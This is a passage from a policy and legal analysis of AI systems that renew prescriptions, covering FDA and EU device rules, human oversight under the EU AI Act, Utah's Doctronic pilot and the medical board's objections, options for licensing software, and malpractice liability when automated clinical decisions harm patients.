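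Utah has left the question to the federal government. IT Brief UK quoted Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, as saying that its philosophy was "to just take care of our side". Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. In July 2026, a spokesperson told reporters that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. The claim that it had authorised none is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's clearance seven months earlier, unless the agency regards UpDoc as dosing software with a conversational interface.

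The FDA has been firmer elsewhere. According to IT Brief UK, it told Whoop, a maker of wearable sensors, that the company could not market a feature for estimating blood pressure without clearance. A wrong blood pressure estimate is not obviously riskier than wrongly renewing a blood thinner prescription.

The FDA's inaction in Utah gives companies less certainty than its policy on single recommendations, which sets out its conditions in a published document. No comparable document covers prescription renewals, so a company entering the market cannot tell which safeguards would keep the FDA from acting. A future administration could also take a different view of products already in use. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that has urged Utah to suspend the programme, quotes Gerke and colleagues' concern that if the FDA does not act against Doctronic, "nothing will happen".

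### Proposals for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It contains 26 questions but proposes no change in policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The paper describes two scales for rating risk. One runs from information that does not direct the user, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Risk generally rises along both (Covington, 2026).

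This approach would address a weakness in the Cures Act conditions, which depend little on how severe a mistake would be. Software that automatically renewed prescriptions would rate high for autonomy, but its rating for consequences would be low for an allergy tablet and high for a blood thinner. The FDA could then require more evidence for software that renewed the blood thinner. The paper does not address whether the FDA already has the legal authority to do this, so Congress might have to act first.

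The FDA (2026) also asked for views on monitoring devices after sale, on the general-purpose models that many products share, and on AI agents that carry out several steps by themselves. Patients, clinicians and companies submitted hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The FDA is also testing ways to allow products into use earlier. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a policy of letting medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later. The FDA's TEMPO pilot, for digital devices that treat chronic conditions, follows a similar principle. Companies can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect and share data on how their devices perform in use, according to Akin's *FDA's TEMPO Pilot Seeks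 to Expand Access to Chronic Disease Technologies*. The pilot covers heart, kidney and metabolic disease, muscle and joint conditions, and behavioural health. The FDA began accepting expressions of interest in January 2026, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins*.

TEMPO at least gives the FDA data and a formal relationship with each company, which the FDA does not appear to have with Doctronic. How well the FDA can judge a device's benefit from the data depends largely on whether the company includes a comparison group. Early access also exposes patients to faults that a review might have found, so it is easier to justify for an app that suggests exercise than for one that changes doses.

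The American Medical Association wants oversight to depend on risk. Its principles for AI, which its board approved in November 2023, call for specified points at which a person intervenes in clinical decisions that AI influences, and for physicians to apply their own judgement earlier in a patient's care when the potential harm is greater. For renewals, this would mean a physician reviews a blood thinner prescription before it goes out, while review afterwards might be enough for an allergy tablet. Utah's original phases instead base the amount of review on how many patients the system has already served, so later patients get less. The state's proposed rules for higher-risk drugs are closer to the association's approach. The association has also warned against treating prescription renewals as routine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

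### Device classes in the European Union

The European Union has no equivalent of the Cures Act's exclusion for advice that a doctor can check. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on French software that helped doctors prescribe. One function used a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses, and the court held that this function was a medical device even though the software did not act on the body. The FDA lists similar interaction alerts among the functions that are not devices. Software that only stores records or looks up general reference information is usually outside the EU rules too.

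Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the class of decision software depends on the harm that a wrong decision could cause.

| Possible result of a decision based on the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm from a decision about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess any device in class IIa or above before it is sold. All four versions of the blood pressure product would therefore need outside assessment, including the ranked list that US law does not regulate. The software's class depends more on the harm it could cause than on whether it advises or acts.

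The EU makes an exception for some devices that both assess and treat a patient. Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators in class III, the highest risk class. The FDA also puts automated defibrillators in class III, but it puts insulin controllers such as Control-IQ in class II.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These systems include any that are medical devices, or safety components of one, if a notified body must assess the device. Article 14 sets out what human oversight of them involves.

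1. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The provider builds safeguards into the system where that is technically feasible, and can specify others for the hospital or clinic to put in place.
3. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves abnormally.
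4. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias.
5. They must be able to interpret the output correctly.
6. They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
7. They must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum review time, but a hospital that gave its doctors 20 seconds to review each order would struggle to show that it had supported them properly.

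Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output. A system that renews prescriptions could comply with retrospective or sampled review if that level of oversight suited the risk. A provider would find it hard to justify reviewing only a monthly sample of renewals for a blood thinner.

Some of the duties are also harder to meet in medicine than they sound. A clinician can reverse a prescription renewal until the patient collects the tablets, but cannot reverse an insulin dose once a pump has delivered it. A pump's safe state is usually its programmed background rate rather than a complete stop.

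Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest protection on the list. In the Pakistani trial, faulty advice swayed physicians despite their training in evaluating AI output. A provider could do more by designing the system to show the original readings first, or to have the clinician record a decision before seeing the software's.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027 under the AI Act, but amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postponed this to August 2, 2028. The Act also lists some high-risk uses separately from device law, including systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. The date for those uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

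The 2028 date may not end up applying to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law so that most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would not apply directly to them. The Commission could then add similar requirements through device law. Until one set of rules or the other takes effect, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main EU safeguard for clinical AI, and it has no list like Article 14's of what the people overseeing a system must be able to do.

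## Who may practise medicine and prescribe when the prescriber is software

FDA clearance lets a company sell a device, but it does not allow the device to practise medicine. In the United States, the federal government decides which drugs and devices companies may sell, while each state decides who may practise medicine. States license doctors, nurses and pharmacists, limit what each profession may do, and can suspend or revoke a licence. In most states, a medical board has these powers over doctors. Utah's board only advises the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which issues the licences.

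This arrangement assumes that products are tools and that people use them. The Federation of State Medical Boards largely kept to that assumption in its first policy on AI, which concentrated on educating clinicians and holding them accountable for how they use AI (FSMB, 2024). The federation also advised boards to review how their states define the practice of medicine, according to JD Supra. A definition that covers only what a person does might not apply to software.

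### When software needs a licence

Sherman (2026), in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a set of slides for a regulators' conference, sorts health care AI into administrative tools, decision support and autonomous systems. With decision support, a credentialed person remains "in the loop, and on the hook". If software recommends lisinopril and a doctor prescribes it, the doctor has practised medicine. A board can discipline the doctor for a careless choice, whether the idea came from software, a textbook or a colleague. The software needs no licence because it has done nothing the law reserves for licensed people. If the software sends the prescription to the pharmacy by itself, it has performed an act reserved for licensed people, but the board has no licence to suspend if the choice is bad.

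This boundary differs slightly from the point of execution. An insulin pump changes doses all night without approval, but it does not prescribe, because a clinician has already ordered the insulin and set up the pump. UpDoc's clinicians likewise set the dosing rule in advance. Hospitals have long used standing orders in the same way, letting a nurse adjust a dose according to a rule that a doctor has signed.

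Doctronic's renewals are harder to fit into this arrangement because the patient has no refills left, so someone has to decide whether to authorise more of the drug.

### The federal rule on prescriptions

States decide who can prescribe, but federal law determines which drugs need a prescription and what counts as one. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and may refill it only with the prescriber's authorisation. Sara Gerke, one of the law professors who question the pilot's legality, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the plain meaning of these words is a licensed human physician. States also let some nurses and other human professionals prescribe. The Act treats a drug dispensed without a valid prescription as misbranded, so a pharmacist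 who fills an invalid order may also break federal law.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed physician approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". On this view, Doctronic's software resembles a nurse working under a standing order.

The comparison holds while a physician approves each renewal in advance, but it weakens once that approval is no longer required. Under a standing order for insulin, a nurse follows set instructions for each glucose reading. Doctronic's software has to judge whether a patient's answers make a renewal suitable, and no physician will have seen those answers before the prescription goes out. The contract allows the company to authorise renewals "using its artificial intelligence technology". Gerke's reading therefore fits the later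 phases better, although the Act does not specify how closely a prescriber must consider each refill, which leaves Utah some room to argue otherwise.

### The Healthy Technology Act

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 that would settle the question. The text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) adds one paragraph to the federal Act, under which an AI system would count as a "practitioner licensed by law" if it met two conditions:

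- A state statute authorises it to prescribe the drug involved.
- The FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it through one of the routes for devices, including emergency use authorisation.

The bill would preserve the division between state and federal powers, because an AI prescriber would need authorisation from both a state and the FDA. Doctronic would not currently qualify, since its system does not appear to have FDA authorisation. It might also fail the state condition, because Utah's statute lets officials suspend rules for a trial, which is not clearly the same as authorising software to prescribe a particular drug. UpDoc has FDA clearance but would still need a state statute before it could prescribe insulin itself.

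The bill does not specify which drugs an AI could prescribe, in which settings, or whether a physician would have to review its decisions, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, called the bill premature partly because it covers both very low-risk and very high-risk drugs. States could address this objection by authorising one drug at a time, and the FDA could limit the uses it clears, but the bill would not require either to do so.

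PolicySoup lists the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 as still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which received it on introduction. Schweikert's 2023 version never left committee. The current bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### The rules Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah did not license Doctronic's software but gave it a temporary exemption through a regulatory mitigation agreement. Under Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026), the AI office cannot grant one alone. The agency that enforces the rules also has to agree, and here that was the Division of Professional Licensing. In the contract, which the Utah Department of Commerce published, the division promises not to enforce three groups of rules:

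- **Unlicensed practice.** The division will not treat the software's renewals as unlawful practice of a licensed profession, as long as the company keeps to the contract.
- **Telehealth.** Utah normally bars telehealth providers from prescribing for a new patient solely on the basis of the patient's own account of their medical history. The contract treats the software as complying if it follows the agreed steps. The software also does not have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.
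- **Professional conduct.** The division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals. This protection covers only clinicians who do not deal directly with the patient or with another health care provider.

The last exemption in the contract creates a poor incentive for named physicians to avoid contacting patients. The protection applies only if the physician contacts no one, so phoning a patient to ask about a persistent cough forfeits it. A careful physician may have little to fear from the ordinary rules, but the incentive remains. The exemption also conflicts with the AI office's assurance that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

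The contract leaves all other laws in force, including federal law and rules on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure. Injured patients keep their legal remedies, and the division can still act against other misconduct. Doctronic is responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs, including any from the FDA.

Either the AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the exemption stops as soon as one notifies the other. If Doctronic breaches its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to correct the breach, the agreement becomes void and the division can enforce its rules again. The medical board cannot end the agreement because it is not a party to it. The contract allows only one extension, but the AI office now says it may grant two.

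### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

| The board's objection | The state's reply |
|---|---|
| The board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. | Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch, and the state adopted many of their suggestions. It would involve the board more in future. |
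| Every refill needs clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. | The software checks for side effects, interactions and continued benefit, and sends complex or conflicting cases to a physician. |
| Patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. | Patients must see a physician at regular intervals, in person or by telehealth. |
| AI or financial motives had overridden the duty to protect patients. | The state has no interest in any company's financial results. |
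| The state should suspend the pilot immediately. | Physicians were approving every renewal, so the pilot would continue. |

The state also reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that members should have agreed the letter in a public meeting.

The state had a reasonable case against immediate suspension, but it did not answer the board's main objection, which matters most in the later phases. The board was concerned about whether anyone with clinical judgement would interpret the answers to the software's questions, and the state replied by listing the subjects those questions cover.

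The board's complaint about consultation was fair. The parties signed the contract in October 2025 and the service began in January, so the state had more than two months to tell the board. The state's reply mentioned other medical reviewers but did not dispute that the board had learned of the pilot late. The exchange about money was less useful. The state denied having a financial interest, but Doctronic plainly has one, and the board may have been referring to that.

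Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in May, arguing that the AI office knows about technology policy and should defer to the board on medicine. This argument is incomplete on legal authority, because the Division of Professional Licensing had also signed. It is stronger on expertise, since the board's members treat patients and its chair is a physician and a pharmacist. Public Citizen also wanted companies to document when clinicians override the software, so that boards do not assume a named physician is really supervising it.

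The board later set up an AI working group, which meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals before the state approves them. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a slide presentation about the group, says it reviews what each system may do and the evidence on the system's competence, oversight and monitoring. The group makes recommendations to the board but has no veto, though future pilots will have to undergo a medical review that Doctronic's did not.

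The state has also amended Doctronic's contract so that the count of 250 before the second phase applies to each group of drugs separately. This matters most for riskier drugs such as blood thinners.

The law firm Hooper Lundy expects that similar disputes could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also let companies test products under relaxed rules.

### State restrictions and the boards' national recommendations

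Other states have passed laws that require people to make certain decisions. The strictest, which Illinois passed in August 2025, covers psychotherapy. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or talk with clients as a therapist would. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it before it is used.

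Texas allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis and treatment recommendations but requires them to review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. California bars insurers from letting an algorithm deny care as medically unnecessary without a decision by a licensed clinician. These laws cover different activities, and a company that complied with them might still not know whether its software may renew a prescription.

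The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a working group in May 2026 to seek a more consistent approach, partly because more states were proposing or running trials like Utah's. The group was to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI in patient care, and its remit included services that sell AI directly to consumers (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

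In December 2026, the federation recommended physician-level standards for autonomous AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, along with tighter oversight and clearer accountability. The federation cannot impose these recommendations itself. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, notes that they could have a major effect on companies if state boards adopt them.

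A "physician-level" standard could mean that software must achieve results as good as a physician's, or that it must be trained, examined and subject to discipline much as a physician is. Software might meet one requirement without the other, for example by matching physicians on 10,000 test cases when no regulator has the power to suspend it.

### Supervision, exemption or a licence

States have three main ways to authorise software that prescribes.

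| | Supervising physician | Temporary exemption | Licence for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the regulator | The physician | The company, under a contract | The company that holds the licence |
| Check before use | The physician's own training and judgement | A safety plan that the state reviews | An examination on the permitted tasks |
| Limits | The physician's scope of practice | Tasks and dates in the contract | Tasks listed in the licence |
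| Early use | The physician supervises | Physician review in stages | Supervised practice |
| How it ends | The physician stops using it, or the board acts against the physician | The state or the company withdraws | The regulator suspends or revokes the licence |

Relying on a supervising physician fits existing law best. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, but always under human accountability. Relying on a physician works if the physician can actually supervise. A physician whose name is on 3,000 prescription renewals a week cannot know much about any of them, and disciplining that physician would do little to correct the software.

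A temporary exemption suits a trial because the state can gather evidence and withdraw it quickly. But officials negotiate each exemption separately with each company, so it does not produce a general standard. Utah's AI office says its agreements do not license AI companies to practise a profession.

A licence would provide that standard. Bressman, who criticised Utah's pilot, has proposed with colleagues a route to licensing like a physician's, with rigorous preparation before release and supervision in use. For example, a regulator might test a system on renewing blood pressure prescriptions, license it for those drugs only, require physicians to supervise its first months of use, and suspend its licence if it performed badly.

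The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has drafted a model state law with fewer safeguards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the version from September 2026. Under it, a company could obtain a two-year provisional licence for AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a human supervising each case. The company would receive a full licence once the AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

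If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. A deadline would protect companies from indefinite delay, but licensing by default makes patients bear the risk when the regulator is slow, and medical graduates are not licensed this way. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa, and neither passed. Even if a state adopted the law, opponents could argue that a licensed company is still not a "practitioner" under the federal Act.

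In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association opposes giving AI a physician's licence. Its October 2026 framework for AI agents requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*), which leaves room for software to do more. These positions are compatible, because a state could authorise software to renew one class of drugs without licensing it as a physician, much as states let optometrists prescribe some eye medicines.

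### Licensing something that can be copied and changed

Limits on scope work better for software than for people. A medical licence usually lets a doctor practise in any field, but employers and professional norms keep dermatologists from performing heart surgery. A software developer can build the limit into the product, so that the system cannot order a drug outside its permitted list.

Examinations also have advantages, because a regulator can give software thousands of cases, repeat them with small changes and include rare emergencies that a candidate doctor might never meet. But a doctor who passes an examination has also spent years with patients and can usually recognise an unfamiliar problem, and the examination relies on this experience without testing it. Software that passes the same examination may fail when a patient describes a symptom in an unusual way. The regulator would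 need to test the whole service, including the conversation with the patient, and keep the questions out of the system's training data.

The examination result would apply only to the version tested, because a company can replace its language model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little in the month after passing. A licence would therefore have to name a version and specify which changes need a new examination. It would have to distinguish a corrected spelling error from a new model, since re-examining the software after every minor correction would delay useful repairs. The FDA already does something similar for devices through its change control plans, and a state could use the same test results instead of creating a second system.

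Supervised practice transfers less well to software. A trainee doctor learns from correction, while software may repeat a mistake until the company fixes it, and the updated version has then had less supervised practice. If software made no serious errors in 250 supervised renewals, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a doctor who renews 5,000 prescriptions a year would make 60 serious errors, and software that renews a million would make 12,000. Software that many patients use therefore needs far more supervised cases than a trainee would.

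The analogy between licensing doctors and licensing software is weakest on discipline. Losing a licence can end a doctor's career, which gives doctors a personal reason to be careful. Suspending software creates no such incentive unless the penalty falls on the company and the people who run it. A company might also retrain a suspended system and apply again under a new name. To prevent this, a regulator would need to track the underlying model and the company's owners as well as the product.

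Suspending a software prescriber's licence would stop every copy at once, whereas suspending one doctor leaves others with the same bad habit still practising. But it would also cut off all the system's patients. If 50,000 people relied on it for their blood pressure tablets, their renewals would fall to clinics that may already be short of doctors. A regulator that licensed such a system would have to require the company to arrange replacement care in advance. Otherwise, the regulator might hesitate to suspend the licence when patients most needed it to.

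## Who is liable when an automated clinical decision causes harm

A regulator can suspend a doctor's licence or end a company's exemption, but neither step compensates an injured patient. The patient usually has to sue for compensation, and whom they can sue depends on who or what made the decision.

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks for a renewal and mentions that their lips have swollen twice in the past month. The swelling could be angioedema, a rare reaction to the drug that can close the airway, and doctors who suspect it stop the drug. The patient gets another 90 tablets anyway. Two weeks later their throat swells, they stop breathing, and they survive with brain damage.

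In an American court, the usual claim against a doctor is negligence. The patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care and injured them as a result. The standard of care traditionally meant the customary practice of other doctors. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

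The defence could dispute causation no matter how the prescription was renewed. It might argue that a food allergy caused the swelling, or that the attack would have happened even without the renewal, since attacks can continue for weeks after a patient stops the drug.

### A doctor accepts the software's advice

In the simplest arrangement, the software recommends renewing a lisinopril prescription, and a doctor reads the patient's answers and agrees. An expert witness would probably testify that a careful doctor would have stopped the drug. The software's advice is no defence by itself, because the doctor was free to reject it. The doctor's employer is also liable for any negligence by the doctor at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong (vicarious liability).

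The patient could also sue the software's maker, either for negligence or under product liability law if the software was defective. The defect may be in how the company made a particular item, in the design or in the warnings. In many states, a patient alleging a design defect must show that a safer design was feasible. Here the patient could point to a simple rule under which the software refers patients to a doctor if they take lisinopril and report swelling.

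American courts disagree about whether software is a product. They have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, not to information or services. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a risk score for bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That ruling came early in a case about a teenager's suicide and does not bind other courts. Dosing or renewal software may be easier to treat as a product because the FDA regulates some of it as a device, but state courts do not have to adopt the FDA's definition.

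The learned intermediary rule gives makers a further defence against claims about warnings. Under this rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn by adequately informing the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. If the company had told doctors that its software sometimes overlooks symptoms that patients describe in their own words, the claim about warnings would probably fail, and the doctor would find it harder to explain why they had not checked. The patient could still sue over the design. The rule also helps the maker of lisinopril, because it already tells doctors on the label to stop the drug if a patient develops angioedema.

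### A doctor rejects correct advice

If the software recommends stopping lisinopril and the doctor renews it anyway, the patient has little basis for suing the software's maker but a stronger case against the doctor, who ignored a correct warning. The doctor could still win by showing that a careful doctor might have disagreed with the software, for example because the patient had a known shellfish allergy and had eaten shellfish before both episodes.

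Few such cases have reached court, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited 2,000 American adults and described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In Germany, court-appointed experts have much of the influence that jurors have in America.

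| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In all four groups, doctors did worst when they rejected AI advice to give standard care. The doctor who ignores advice to stop lisinopril is in this position, because stopping it is the standard response to suspected angioedema. Doctors gained little or nothing by rejecting advice to give unusual care. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, but these results suggest that it may not.

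However, the effect may have weakened. Among Americans, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 1.9 points in 2020 and 0.7 in 2023. Every average rating in the later experiment was also above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think that a careful doctor could have made any of these decisions. The ratings indicate which choices carry more legal risk, but not how often a doctor would lose a lawsuit. They also come from a single cancer case, without the opposing experts who would testify in a real trial.

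Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against radiologists over missed findings. In one case, a radiologist had failed to see bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What participants learned about AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
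| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | About a third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly three quarters |

A radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI was worse off legally than one who had no AI. Information about the AI's errors helped the defence, so a hospital that measures its software's error rates may also be better able to defend its doctors.

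These results give doctors a reason to agree with software even when they have doubts. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that patients would undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result. Protecting doctors who follow AI would also make them more likely to rely on it even when its advice seemed odd, according to *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a commentary on the first experiment.

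### A doctor approves the renewal in a batch

In the batch arrangement, the renewal is one of 60 orders that a doctor approves in 20 minutes. The patient's remark about swollen lips is in the conversation but not in the AI's summary, which is all the doctor reads. The patient can sue the doctor for approving the renewal without checking the patient's answers. A jury may sympathize with a doctor who has a heavy workload, but the workload does not usually lower the standard of care.

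The hospital may also be liable for its own negligence. Courts in many states hold that hospitals owe patients a direct duty to choose competent staff, maintain safe equipment, and adopt and enforce adequate rules. The patient would have to prove that the hospital knew, or should have known, that its review process was unsafe, and that a proper review would have caught the swelling. The ordering system's log would show how long the doctor had spent on each approval. If the hospital had tested its doctors by planting errors in the queue and found that they missed most of them, its failure to act would be strong evidence against it. Hospitals might avoid running these tests for fear of creating such evidence, although many states keep some internal quality reviews out of court.

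Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment on how a radiologist's method of review affects jurors' judgments. In March 2026 the researchers published the responses of 282 people to the case of the brain bleed that AI flagged and the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Reading the scan independently first can therefore help protect the doctor from liability, as well as protecting the patient.

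*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026), an economic analysis, describes how developers can design both the AI's recommendation and the record on which liability later depends. For example, a system might log a doctor's click as "reviewed and approved" without recording that the doctor never opened the conversation.

### Supervisors who take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one with little control over the system. Elish called this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the human operator absorbs blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

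One of Elish's examples was the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, suddenly had to take over. Elish argued that automation had helped create the conditions for the pilots' mistakes, which many accounts blamed for the crash. The doctor approving 60 renewals is in a similar position, because someone else chose the software, designed the summary format and set the pace.

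A company can also point to human reviewers to defend its software. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth by families of patients on its Medicare plans. The families allege that an algorithm, nH Predict, wrongly denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew 90% of the algorithm's denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and never made coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the families' contract claims proceed, partly because the plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. A hospital that promised patients a physician's review could face a similar claim if that review were nominal.

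One reply to Elish is that a doctor, unlike a pilot in an emergency, can refuse to take part. If signing carried no liability, doctors would have less reason to object to an unsafe queue. This argument is persuasive for a doctor who owns the practice, but less so for an employee whose manager sets the workload.

Patients can sue several defendants, and an insurer or employer usually pays. The doctor's career can still suffer, because American insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals check before hiring.

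Surveys differ on whom people blame. Khullar and colleagues found that 66% of the American public thought physicians should be liable for an error in care delivered with AI, compared with 33% for the software vendor and 23% for the health care organisation. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold vendors liable (44%). *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* found that people held hospitals more responsible, and were more likely to consider suing, when an injury involved AI than when it involved only a physician. The reaction was milder when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

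Elish's argument applies well to the batch reviewer but poorly to a doctor who had the patient's full answers and ten minutes to read them. A jury can account for this difference by putting more of the fault on the hospital in the batch reviewer's case, provided the patient sues the hospital and obtains its records. Healthcare in Europe's *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* reports a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas that organisations increasingly expect physicians to use AI to minimise errors, even though suitable laws are not yet in place.

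### The software acts under a doctor's protocol

A doctor may instead write a protocol for renewing lisinopril and let the software apply it without seeing each request. A claim against the doctor would then concern the protocol. If it did not list swelling as a reason to stop the drug, the patient would argue that a careful doctor would have listed it. If it did list swelling but the software missed the patient's mention of it, the stronger claim is against the company, and the doctor has a good defence unless they knew that the software often missed symptoms. The doctor might also deny owing a duty to a patient they had never met, but that is hard to argue when their name is on the prescription.

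According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, every prescription in Utah's pilots is issued under a named physician's licence, so that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". The state has promised not to discipline Doctronic's named prescribers, but this promise does not cover lawsuits, so in the later phases a physician could face a malpractice claim over a renewal they never saw. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability.

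The learned intermediary rule is also weaker under a protocol, because it assumes that a doctor will weigh the maker's warning against a particular patient's needs, and no doctor does so. American courts faced a similar problem with mass vaccination in the 1960s and 1970s, and some held that a vaccine maker had to ensure that warnings reached patients when clinics vaccinated everyone without a doctor's individual judgement. A court could apply the same reasoning to automated renewals, though the company has a better argument than the vaccine makers had, because a doctor wrote the protocol.

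If the company does have to warn patients directly, a general notice that AI makes mistakes may not be enough. A more useful warning would tell patients on lisinopril to stop taking it and get medical help if their lips, tongue or face swell.

### The software acts alone

If no doctor approves a prescription renewal or writes the protocol for it, an injured patient has no doctor to sue. The patient cannot sue the software either, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The main claim is against the company that runs the software, for negligence in designing, testing or monitoring it, or for a defective product. The company also has little basis for using the learned intermediary rule, which lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, because no doctor is involved.

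The patient would need evidence of what the software received and how it responded. In its proposal, which is in the contract published by the Utah Department of Commerce, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review. The patient's lawyer could use the logs to show that the patient had told the software about swollen lips, and could rerun the conversation to see how often the software missed this. If the company had since replaced the model, the test would require a saved copy of the old version.

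The company might argue that renewing a prescription is a service, not a product. Utah and Doctronic have taken a similar position on federal device law, treating the software as part of the practice of medicine. But if the software practises medicine, the patient can argue that the company owes them the care a reasonable doctor would provide, and the company would struggle to argue that its software is neither a product nor a medical practitioner.

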